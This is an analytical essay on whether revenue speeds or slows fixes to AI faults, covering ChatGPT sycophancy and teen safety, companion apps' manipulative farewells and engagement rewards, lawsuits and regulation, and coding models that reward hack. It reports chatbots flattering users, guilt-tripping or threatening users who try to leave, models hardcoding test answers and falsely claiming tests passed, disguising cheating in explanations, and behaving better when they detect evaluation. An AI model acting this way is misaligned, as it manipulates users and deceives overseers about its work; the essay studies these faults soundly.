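OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement" and says it builds ChatGPT to help people "thrive and reach their goals". It argues that return visits show usefulness, which is plausible for most uses. Someone who gets help with a spreadsheet and comes back a few days later with a tax question has probably found ChatGPT useful. Bing's engineers made a similar assumption about people who returned to search.

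The argument is weakest for the heaviest users. In late 2024, OpenAI and MIT researchers analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited 981 people to use it every day for a month. The people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not prove that heavy use does harm, because loneliness may have led people to use ChatGPT more. Still, rising hours or visits are not evidence that these users are doing well.

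OpenAI could protect its most attached users with very little effect on its goal of 5 per cent growth in daily users. Suppose 60 per cent of weekly users open ChatGPT on a given day, but everyone with heightened attachment does. The attached group, 0.15 per cent of weekly users, would then make up 0.25 per cent of daily users. If they all left, the company would lose a twentieth of the growth it wanted.

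Changing the tone for everyone else could reduce daily use much more. If a slightly colder manner made 3 per cent of ordinary users stop visiting daily, the loss would equal more than half of the goal. A target for daily users therefore puts little pressure on crisis safeguards and a lot on everyday warmth. One of OpenAI's tests fits this pattern. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT "safety summaries" to help it recognise dangers that emerge gradually across messages, the company found no meaningful difference in which responses users preferred.

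### Lawsuits as a cost

Lawsuits gave OpenAI a financial reason to be more careful. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him practical instructions shortly before his death. His parents sued in August. By November, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits. The New York Times had also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people were hospitalized and three died.

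A court still has to decide whether ChatGPT helped cause a death, as one suit claims. The newspaper counted crises that happened during conversations, but its count doesn't establish that the conversations caused them. But OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a California court had combined several of the mental health cases into one proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. The company asked people to reserve judgement until the facts emerged. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has also sued OpenAI and Altman over ChatGPT. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, considers the suit a likely model for other plaintiffs and a signal to legislators, whether or not Florida wins.

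The potential cost of lawsuits is large. Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by 29 states that addictive features of its social media harm children, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Media Rates ChatGPT for Teens an "Unacceptable Risk"* (2026). OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. The suits don't account for all of OpenAI's safety work, though, because its head of safety systems had already presented plans to protect vulnerable users in June.

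Litigation also puts the most pressure on faults that companies can fix with little loss of usage. A bereaved family may sue, but someone who lost their savings on a business that ChatGPT had praised would struggle to prove that the praise caused the loss, and someone who became slightly more stubborn in arguments would never try. Lawsuits can therefore lead to better crisis responses while leaving ordinary flattery unchanged. They may still reveal more about flattery if they bring out internal documents, as the antitrust case against Google did.

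### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of safeguards and features for users aged 13 to 17. The company promised that ChatGPT would not encourage these users to depend on it emotionally or imply that it had feelings. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a test of those promises. The organization's staff ran a set of prompts in July and early August and ran the same prompts again after the launch, for a total of more than 4,000.

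ChatGPT was rated an "unacceptable risk". It reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay, but it missed more than a quarter of the cases in which psychiatrists had decided beforehand that a teenager needed a crisis referral. It also still spoke like a friend when testers treated it as a person.

ChatGPT's responses also depended on the source of the risk. When testers described a risk from another person, it pointed them to a trusted adult in 94 per cent of crisis prompts. It rarely did so when the possible risk was their relationship with ChatGPT, such as a crush on it or a wish to talk to it all night. One tester said that friends thought the tester talked to ChatGPT too much. ChatGPT accepted the concern but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." The MIT laboratory had found a similar weakness a year earlier.

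The teen version of ChatGPT had mostly dropped the follow-up questions that keep a conversation going, but it still invited users to continue in other ways, even in crises. It told a simulated teenager who was becoming psychotic that they could "keep talking with me about what you're noticing". A rule against ending responses with a question would produce this result if nobody had also defined the rule's purpose, though the test cannot show what OpenAI changed.

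Some invitations to keep talking are appropriate. A crisis counsellor also tries to keep a frightened person talking. In one of OpenAI's October 2025 examples of good behaviour, the reply to a delusional user suggested professional help, said "Let's keep talking" and ended with a question. Clinicians had worked on the standards behind these examples. An invitation is harmful when it takes the place of human help, so a test has to cover the whole reply, not just its last line.

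The homework features raise the same conflict between what users ask for and what is good for them. With the tutoring mode off, ChatGPT reminded students about it in 91 per cent of runs. It still completed all 80 assignments, compared with about 80 per cent of assignments before the launch. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI deliberately lets teenagers leave the tutoring mode, even during study hours a parent has set.

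OpenAI disputed the assessment, mainly on the grounds that many of the parent and teen accounts had not finished linking when testers checked whether parents would receive alerts. This could explain many of the missing alerts, although Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough. The linking delay does not explain why ChatGPT sounded like a friend. OpenAI also said that it was showing crisis lines to more users under 18, but that increase doesn't measure how many teenagers needed a crisis line and weren't shown one.

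OpenAI also reported that teenagers used ChatGPT for an average of less than 15 minutes a day, and that fewer than 2 per cent spent more than three hours on it without a break. Teenagers stopped within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations that included a reminder to take a break, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have stopped anyway. The averages suggest that most teenagers are not absorbed in ChatGPT, though 2 per cent would still be 20,000 in every million. According to Bot Mutiny, which summarises reporting by TechCrunch, OpenAI did not answer when asked whether it judges the teen version by conversation length.

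OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so differences between the rounds may not come from the teen safeguards. Common Sense Media did not measure how often its graders agreed, and it did not test ChatGPT's optional personalities. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) also discloses funding for the organization's Youth AI Safety Institute from some of the companies whose products the institute reviews. These limits weaken the before-and-after comparison more than they weaken the examples of ChatGPT presenting itself as a friend.

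### A new Model Spec

Three weeks later OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A chatbot that made someone dependent on its approval would fail that standard even if every answer were true and the user were delighted.

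The new Spec also gives guidance on using past conversations and memories to infer what people want. Better context could help ChatGPT detect that a user is becoming isolated, but also infer what that user likes to hear. OpenAI had found in 2025 that memory sometimes made flattery worse. The company dropped much of its detailed style guidance, which leaves more to the model's judgement.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new spec similar in substance to the old one. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Flattery is often a difficult case, since a supportive answer and a sycophantic one may differ only in whether the user's idea deserves support.

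A better Spec is weak evidence of better behaviour, because the old one already told models not to be sycophantic when OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, says that OpenAI's current models do not yet fully reflect the new version and that the company is exploring new training methods to fix this.

### Less flattery, or less obvious flattery?

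In September 2026, TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported that users found recent versions of ChatGPT less relentlessly agreeable than GPT-4o. The writer, Becca Caddy, wondered whether the flattery had gone or just become harder to spot.

Users are not very good at telling whether the correction lasted. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from July to December 2025, starting a month before GPT-5's release. Some people still complained of praise at the start of every answer and an offer of more help at the end. One user with health anxiety wrote that ChatGPT 5 agreed with everything, supplied illness statistics that fed the anxiety and then offered to continue. But another remembered the April version of GPT-4o as objective and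 the versions after May as flattering, which is nearly the reverse of what OpenAI reported.

The researchers searched for words connected with sycophancy, so their collection cannot show how common it was. Some users caught flattery by testing ChatGPT with ideas they knew were bad or by asking a competing chatbot the same question. Others, especially people dealing with trauma or isolation, wanted affirmation and found it helpful, so Noshin and colleagues argue against trying to eliminate sycophancy everywhere.

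The 2026 tests by Meta's researchers still found that newer models often agreed inappropriately with users who seemed closed to disagreement. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reports safer responses to harmful requests and more consistent limits for users under 18. These gains are useful, but a model that refuses harmful requests can still flatter users, for example by calling a poor novel brilliant.

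On balance, sycophancy in ChatGPT fell substantially between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but some of what remains is harder to see. The evidence for the fall is much stronger than the evidence for these subtler forms, because OpenAI's figures and an independent experiment give roughly the same size for it. The evidence for subtler forms is mostly examples, such as the teen version's invitations to keep talking. These examples show that some faults survived the correction, but not that they became more common as obvious flattery declined. To find out, researchers would need to run the same long conversations on each new version of ChatGPT and have people grade them without knowing which version they were reading.

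## What happens when retention is the product, as in companion apps?

A companion app sells a continuing relationship with a character, such as a friend, a mentor or a lover, so its owner has little commercial reason to treat attachment as a fault. OpenAI could lose the users most attached to ChatGPT and still come close to its growth target, but a companion app depends on its most attached users because they are its best customers.

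### How companion apps earn money

Companion apps sell subscriptions and extra features, and many show advertisements. According to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*, Character.AI, one of the best-known services, made most of its revenue in 2025 from a $9.99 monthly subscription that included voice calls with its chatbots. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five popular apps and found that all five used manipulative design to increase spending and use. One of them, HiWaifu, plays a full-screen video advertisement whenever the user opens a chat and suggests similar characters whenever the user closes one. Another, Linky, sets daily tasks and has a game centre with slot machines.

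Return visits matter most to an app that lives on subscriptions. If the same share of subscribers cancels every month, then

average revenue per subscriber = monthly price / monthly cancellation rate.

At $10 a month, a subscriber brings in $50 on average if 20 per cent cancel each month. If 15 per cent cancel, the average is about $67, so the company earns a third more from the same number of sign-ups at the same price.

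Session length matters more to an app that shows advertisements than to one that sells subscriptions, because a longer session can include more ads. A subscriber who talks all night pays the same as one who talks for ten minutes but costs the company more in computing. The company still has a reason to want long sessions if absorbed users are more likely to renew or buy extras.

### Chai's engagement reward

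Chai Research has an app that lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. Most reward models predict which reply a person would prefer, but in 2023 Chai built one that predicted whether the person would keep talking. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how it worked.

Chai had 50 million partial conversations from its app and labelled the replies automatically based on what users did next, so users supplied training data without having to rate anything. Under the simplest label, a reply was good if the user sent another message and bad if the conversation ended there. Under a second, a reply was good unless the user pressed the button that asks for a different one. Under a third, a reply was good only if the user sent another message and didn't press that button.

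Chai used this reward to choose between replies, not to retrain the chatbot. The chatbot wrote four possible replies to each message, the reward model scored them, and the app showed the user the highest-scoring one. This selection can change a chatbot's behaviour a great deal. Suppose a fifth of the replies a chatbot might write are clingy, and the reward model always scores those highest. The chance that at least one of four replies is clingy is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent, so users would see clingy replies about three times as often as before. With 16 candidates, 97 per cent of the replies users see would be clingy.

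The company then tested the three labels on new users for 30 days. The table gives the change relative to users whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 in 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the combined label would have raised that to 13. Chai's staff wrote the paper, and it has placeholders in place of some results, but the retention gains are several times their margins of error.

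The label that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. Some replies apparently keep a person typing today without giving them much reason to come back. Chai corrected for this by combining the labels. Bing's analysts had valued return visits as a sign that searchers were satisfied, but Irvine and colleagues wanted retention for its own sake, as a figure that commercial companies often try to maximise. They did not measure whether the people who stayed were happier or less lonely.

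The first label also tends to penalise replies that accept a goodbye. Suppose a user writes that it is time for bed. A reply of "sleep well" will probably end the conversation and count as a failure, while a reply that hints at a secret will probably get one more message and count as a success. A reward model trained on enough of these examples could learn to favour the hint, even if nobody at the company had considered this case.

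### What the apps do at goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, between 11.5 and 23.2 per cent included a farewell, rising to more than half among the longest. The most absorbed users are therefore the most likely to tell the app they are about to leave.

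The researchers then audited six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play a user, exchange four messages with a companion and say it was leaving. They ran 200 of these conversations per app, 1,200 in all, and two researchers judged each reply. The researchers call these "real farewells" in the abstract, but the user was simulated and only the apps' replies were real.

PolyBuzz tried to keep the user from leaving in 59 per cent of its replies, Talkie in 57 per cent, Replika in 31 per cent, Character.AI in 26.5 per cent and Chai in 13.5 per cent, while the sixth app, Flourish, never did. The average without Flourish is 37.4 per cent, down from 43 per cent in an earlier version of the paper.

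The manipulative replies fell into six groups. Some suggested that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something they would miss, or claimed that the companion would suffer. Others pressed the user with questions, described physically stopping the user from leaving, or ignored the goodbye.

After the audit, the researchers ran experiments. The abstract lists four, with 3,300 American adults, but the body of the paper describes three, with 3,458 people after exclusions. The researchers preregistered all three. In the first, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes to a companion called Jessie and then sent a goodbye. Jessie answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative lines taken from the audit, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In the last, 1,137 people read a single goodbye on a fictional app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would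 be to stop using such an app and to speak badly of it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent after goodbye | Intention to quit the app | Intention to criticise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral | – | 0.23 | 46 | 35 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 43 | 36 |
| "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave" | 13% | 1.59 | 74 | 67 |
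| "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 | 52 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 | 39 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 | 62 |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some replies used several tactics. Ignoring the goodbye, which the researchers did not test, made up another 3 per cent.

All five lines kept people chatting longer. The promise of "one more thing" produced the paper's headline figure, an increase in messages of up to 14 times. That multiple is large partly because people who got a polite farewell sent almost no messages. In absolute terms, the line added about three messages and 82 seconds. That is a small intrusion, but an app can repeat it at every goodbye.

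Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, those who heard that Jessie had something more to say and those who got an ordinary goodbye both rated their enjoyment at about 57 out of 100. The first group rated their curiosity much higher, at about 68 against 51. The trick worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

In the first experiment, anger helped explain the extra messages people sent after each of the five lines, but not the extra time they spent. People sent a quick retort and left. One told Jessie, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Others stayed polite, and one reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough". Of 250 people who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. The evidence that enjoyment did not rise comes from a direct comparison of randomly assigned groups.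 The evidence that anger and curiosity caused the extra messages is weaker, because participants rated their feelings afterwards.

Begging and physical restraint raised people's intention to quit by more than 20 points and their intention to criticise the app by more than 25. The most effective line raised neither. A company that corrected its app based on cancellations and complaints would therefore remove the begging and keep the most effective line. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas advised apps that earn money from engagement to reconsider these tactics, or at least to use "only some of them". This is sensible commercial advice, but it would leave users with the tactics they are least likely to notice.

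Harvard VPAL's 2026 summary of the research, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, adds that curiosity has less effect on people who sense an intention to manipulate them. If so, developers benefit from hiding the tactic, because users are then less likely to resist or resent it.

The experiments measured what people said about an unfamiliar app after one exchange. Real users might behave differently, since someone who has talked to the same companion for a year may find its pleading touching or feel unable to leave. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people aged 18 to 25 who were or had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed users into talking longer, claimed to need their care and pushed the relationship forward. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking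 up. Chen and Hiniker recruited participants through online forums and by contacting people who had posted about their experiences, so the interviews can't establish how common this behaviour is. They do show that the behaviour in the audit also occurs in long relationships, where guilt may affect users more than it did after 15 minutes with Jessie.

### Design or accident?

The audit's data do not fit well with the idea that the companies trained their apps to keep users from leaving. Chai is the only company here known to have built a reward from continued conversation, and its rate of manipulative replies was the lowest of the five, although it may have changed its methods since 2023. If companies had tuned their apps' replies to goodbyes for engagement, we would also expect the most effective line to be the most common. It made up only 16 per cent of the manipulative replies, while restraint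 and begging, which drive people away, made up about a third.

Part of the behaviour may come from the characters. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character such as a jealous vampire will object when someone leaves. Romantic novels in the models' training data may also contribute. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics come from optimisation, developers' instructions or fine-tuning.

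A company can still be responsible for a behaviour it did not plan if it could see the behaviour and left it in place. Anyone at these companies could have tested for it by saying goodbye to their own product 200 times. Flourish, a wellness app, shows that it is technically possible to build an app that lets users leave. It is run by a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose as well as profit. In 200 test goodbyes, it did not once try to keep the user from leaving. If it did so in more than 1.5 per cent of goodbyes, the chance of seeing none in 200 would be below 5 per cent.

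Flourish is weaker evidence that companies can afford restraint, because unlike the other five apps it sold no premium extras when the researchers tested it. Chai is better evidence, because it carried advertisements and sold extras but still tried to keep users from leaving less than a quarter as often as PolyBuzz did. Companies under similar commercial pressure evidently have considerable choice in how hard their apps try to hold on to users.

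### Character.AI in court

Character.AI faced the most serious legal consequences of any companion app. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself following months of conversations with one of its chatbots. Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* records three suits that other families filed on a single day in September 2025, two in Colorado and one in New York, over suicide, attempted suicide and sexual content involving minors. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. Because they settled, no jury decided whether the chatbots had contributed to the deaths.

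By then, the company had removed users under 18 from its main product. Sacra's *Character AI* reports that in October 2025 the company announced a two-hour daily limit on their conversations, ahead of a full ban on open-ended chat from 25 November. Teenagers could still use other features. This was a drastic correction for a company that needed users, and it followed a year of lawsuits. It restricted who could talk to the characters without changing how they behaved, so adults kept the same product.

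Kentucky sued in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* notes that the law firm representing the state had helped lead the litigation over opioids and social media addiction, and predicts many more such suits.

On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for Chapter 11, the US bankruptcy procedure that lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would close the service if nobody made a workable offer. It expected to complete a sale by the end of November or early December. Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023. It now had more than $50 million in debt and a baseline bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. CBS News'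 *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) says Disney's offer is for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to the company's intellectual property.

### Did manipulation fail to pay?

A company built on attachment harmed some of its users, their families sued, regulators took notice and the business collapsed. If that is what usually happens, an optimist could conclude that the market and the courts will correct companion apps without further help.

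The accounts do not support this reading. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays the figures that 404 Media, a technology news site, found in the chief executive's declaration to the court:

| Item | Average or peak, per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | $7.0 million |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | $2.5 million |
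| Subscription revenue at its peak | $2.8 million |
| Revenue from all sources at its peak | $5.3 million |

In 2026, computing and salaries together cost Character.ai about $9.5 million a month. Even if the company had matched its best month ever throughout the year, it would have lost more than $4 million a month before legal costs. By August it was losing $8 to $9 million a month, which it described as an improvement. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company told the court that legal costs had contributed to its financial trouble, but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them.

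A company in bankruptcy has some reason to blame its costs rather than its conduct, and the lawsuits probably did more damage than the legal bills show. They may have scared off investors, and they helped bring about the ban on minors, which presumably reduced use. But the gap between computing costs and revenue already existed in 2024, when the first family had only just sued.

The figures also suggest that more engagement could have increased Character.AI's losses. According to PYMNTS, the company had 20 million monthly users in February 2025. At $10 million a month, computing cost about 50 cents per user, while revenue at its peak was about 27 cents. Suppose a chatbot designed to keep people talking had increased everyone's use by 20 per cent, and computing costs and revenue had risen in proportion. Costs would have gone up by 10 cents per user and revenue by about 5, so the company would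 have lost about 5 cents more per user each month.

That result depends on the price of computing. If it fell to 10 cents per user, the same 20 per cent would add 2 cents of cost and 5 cents of revenue, and clinging would be profitable. Character.AI had already switched to cheaper chips and to models that other companies give away. It had also added advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, which tie revenue more closely to use. If a company with lower costs bought it, each extra hour of conversation could be profitable.

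One bankruptcy does not show how manipulative apps fare against honest ones. In the audit, Character.AI tried to keep users from leaving less than half as often as PolyBuzz or Talkie. Finding out whether manipulation is profitable would require comparing apps that have similar costs but respond differently to goodbyes, or persuading a company to publish a long experiment on its own users. De Freitas and colleagues come closest to this, and their results suggest that crude manipulation drives customers away while subtler manipulation may not.

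The bankruptcy gave the states some leverage over what happens next. Bot Mutiny reports that a group of state attorneys general told the court on 14 October that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy, and reserved the right to object. The assets include millions of people's conversations with characters they may have loved, which would be useful for training a more engaging companion.

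### What the law reaches

New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours if it continues. Operators must also have a procedure for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service.

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires companion app operators to disclose that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and to publish a procedure for handling talk of suicide. For users they know to be minors, operators must also suggest a break at least every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

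A companion that begs its user not to leave can comply with both laws, as long as it has disclosed that it is software and does not mishandle a crisis. The Bennett School (2025), a public policy institute at Cambridge, doubts that disclosure achieves much, since people may know they are talking to code and feel the same way regardless. It quotes a Reddit user with an AI partner who wrote, "I don't doubt the reality of my relationship with her". The experiments also suggest that disclosure has limited effect, because everyone who lingered with Jessie knew it was a chatbot.

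California came close to regulating how companion apps pursue engagement. As first introduced, SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companions from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. A second bill, AB 1064, would have kept children away from companions that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, including optimising engagement at the expense of their safety guardrails. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that the state could not prepare young people for AI by "preventing their use of these tools altogether".

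Newer state laws address goodbyes more directly. Washington's HB 2225, passed in 2026 and due to take effect in January 2027, requires operators to take reasonable measures against manipulative engagement techniques when the user is a minor. These techniques include simulating distress or loneliness when the user tries to leave. Oregon passed a law with similar protections the same year. Such rules would cover "Please don't leave, I need you!" but perhaps not "Before you go, I want to say one more thing", which expresses no distress and works better. The laws also protect adults much less.

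The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has so far mostly requested information. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they measure harm to children and how they make money from engagement. Chen and Hiniker cite an earlier FTC case involving manufactured affection, against Match Group, whose dating service had used messages such as "someone likes you" to draw people back or sell them subscriptions. The resulting order restricts deceptive advertising and requires clearer disclosures and easier cancellation, but it does not limit the company's efforts to keep people using the service.

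De Freitas and colleagues argue that manipulative goodbyes fit the FTC's description of dark patterns (designs that undermine a consumer's choices) and fall under the European Union's rules on manipulative AI. The European ban applies only if a technique causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Holding a user's curiosity for 82 seconds is unlikely to meet that standard. Months of isolation might, but a regulator would have to link the isolation to the technique.

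These rules require a notice or a procedure for emergencies, and the newest laws ban certain kinds of reply, but none restricts what a company may reward. A company could obey them all by filtering out the banned replies and still use the same engagement reward to choose among the rest, which would favour whichever reply kept people longest. Lawsuits may reach further than the statutes, because a plaintiff can argue that the design itself was defective.

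A law aimed at the training objective would also need careful wording. Chai trained a separate model on engagement, not the chatbot itself, and used that model to choose among the chatbot's replies. A ban on training companions to maximise engagement might not have covered this. Such a ban also would not cover a company that trained two companions on harmless rewards, tested both on live users and released the one that people found harder to leave.

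## When does revenue speed a correction, and when does it slow one?

Revenue can push a company to correct a faulty proxy or to leave it alone, depending on whether customers notice the fault and mind it. A company that sells a coding assistant has more commercial reason to correct its product than the owner of a companion app, because its customers may leave if the code doesn't work.

### Who notices and who minds

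A customer here is anyone whose money or continued use the company wants to keep.

| | Customer minds, or would if they knew | Customer does not mind |
|---|---|---|
| **Customer notices** | A coding assistant makes a program pass its tests without solving the problem | A user knows that a chatbot flatters them and enjoys it |
| **Customer does not notice** | A coding assistant misdescribes what its program does | A sales model invents a product feature, and the shop using the model sells more |

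A programmer who finds fake code can complain or switch to a competitor, so the fault costs the company money. But removing flattery that users enjoy may reduce revenue. A hidden fault that customers would mind has little effect on revenue until someone exposes it. When a customer benefits from a fault without noticing it, someone else is usually harmed, such as a shopper who bought a product for a feature it doesn't have.

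A fault can change category, as GPT-4o's flattery probably did for many people once they saw screenshots of other users' conversations.

### Coding models that cheat on their tests

Programmers check code with tests, which run it on examples and compare the results with the expected answers. AI developers use such tests as a reward signal. Suppose a model has to write a function that squares any number, and the tests try only 2 and 3. A program that returns 4 for 2 and 9 for 3 will pass even if it fails for every other number.

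Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, often did this. One customer complained that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, kept writing in the answers for 1, 2 and 3, and that asking again didn't help. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports similar behaviour in OpenAI's o1 and o3. METR looked for suspiciously high scores from o3, then read every attempt at the affected tasks and found many more cases.

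In its system card for the Claude 4 models, Anthropic describes what it changed after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It improved the software that monitored training for cheating, trained reviewers to recognise it, and made the reward and the training tasks harder to exploit. It also ran three kinds of test throughout training:

- Anthropic selected hard problems on which the older model had tended to cheat, though each had an honest solution. It looked for cheating with its monitoring software and by running the finished code on tests that the model had not seen.
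- It wrote tasks that were impossible because of a hidden fault, such as a test with the wrong expected answer. It tried these with a plain request and with an added instruction to report a faulty task rather than cheat.
- It measured cheating in two of its training environments.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model cheated.

| Test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
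|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems, monitoring software | 44 | 9 | 4 |
| Hard problems, unseen tests | 23 | 13 | 12 |
| Impossible tasks, plain request | 78 | 51 | 51 |
| Impossible tasks, told not to cheat | 80 | 19 | 7 |
| Training environment 1 | 54 | 15 | 13 |
| Training environment 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Anthropic reports average reductions of 67 per cent for Opus 4 and 69 per cent for Sonnet 4. The Opus figure seems to predate Anthropic's correction of one of the rates from 5 to 19 per cent. A simple average of the corrected rates gives a reduction of about 61 per cent.

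Anthropic chose the hard problems because the older model had failed on them, so they exaggerate the improvement. The impossible tasks are a fairer comparison, and both new models still cheated on them about half the time when given a plain request. But the new models responded to instructions much better than the older model did. In one task, a test expected the wrong value for an integral. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that value into its program even though the user had forbidden this, then said all the tests had passed. Given the same instruction, Opus 4 told the user that the test was wrong.

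Later progress looks slower. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's hacking rate on impossible coding problems as 37.5 per cent, or 20 per cent when it was told not to cheat. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had rates of 45 and 37.5 per cent. Anthropic may have made the problems harder since 2025, so these figures are only roughly comparable with the table.

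In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, published a comparison of how often models cheat when they work as agents, and the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated far less than those from SpaceXAI and Google. The test used 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent (InternetUA, 2026, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*). The rate was 50.9 per cent for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

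These results fit the idea that paying customers speed up a correction, but they also show that paying customers aren't enough, because Google and SpaceXAI sell models to programmers too. Anthropic does not attribute its changes to customers' complaints, and it had another reason to make them, since reward hacking can spread to worse behaviour. But it clearly expects customers to care. Its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) advertises that the model is much less likely than other recent models to exceed the limits it is given.

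### Cheating that customers miss

Customers push a company to fix cheating only when they find it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks designed to tempt models into cheating. It cheated about 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5. When the tester first skimmed the answers that the grading software had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's explanations made the software look mistaken. On a closer look, the tester found that the explanations gave slightly different numbers from those in the code, and the differences changed what the solutions did. A busy customer would be even less likely to catch this.

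On one task, adding a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent but barely affected its predecessor's. These results come from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative, but they are a reason to doubt that a model that rarely cheats on a test it can recognise will be as honest when it works for customers.

Some cheating even helps a company sell its model, because customers may choose a model for its benchmark score. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, ran a standard set of programming problems under normal conditions and again under stricter ones. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 91.2 to 82.0 per cent. Part of the inflated scores came from access to known fixes for the problems, which don't exist for a customer's new bug. Unless somebody runs the stricter test, the developer benefits from the higher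 score. Cursor concluded that newer models cheat on such benchmarks far more than older ones, though OpenAI's models did not show the same increase. Cursor sells its own model, but disclosed that it had the largest gap in one part of the study.

### Why an A/B test misses welcome flattery

If an assistant writes fake code, the program eventually fails, but flattery may never cause a failure that the user traces back to the chatbot. The company therefore has to look for flattery, and an A/B test is the wrong tool for finding it.

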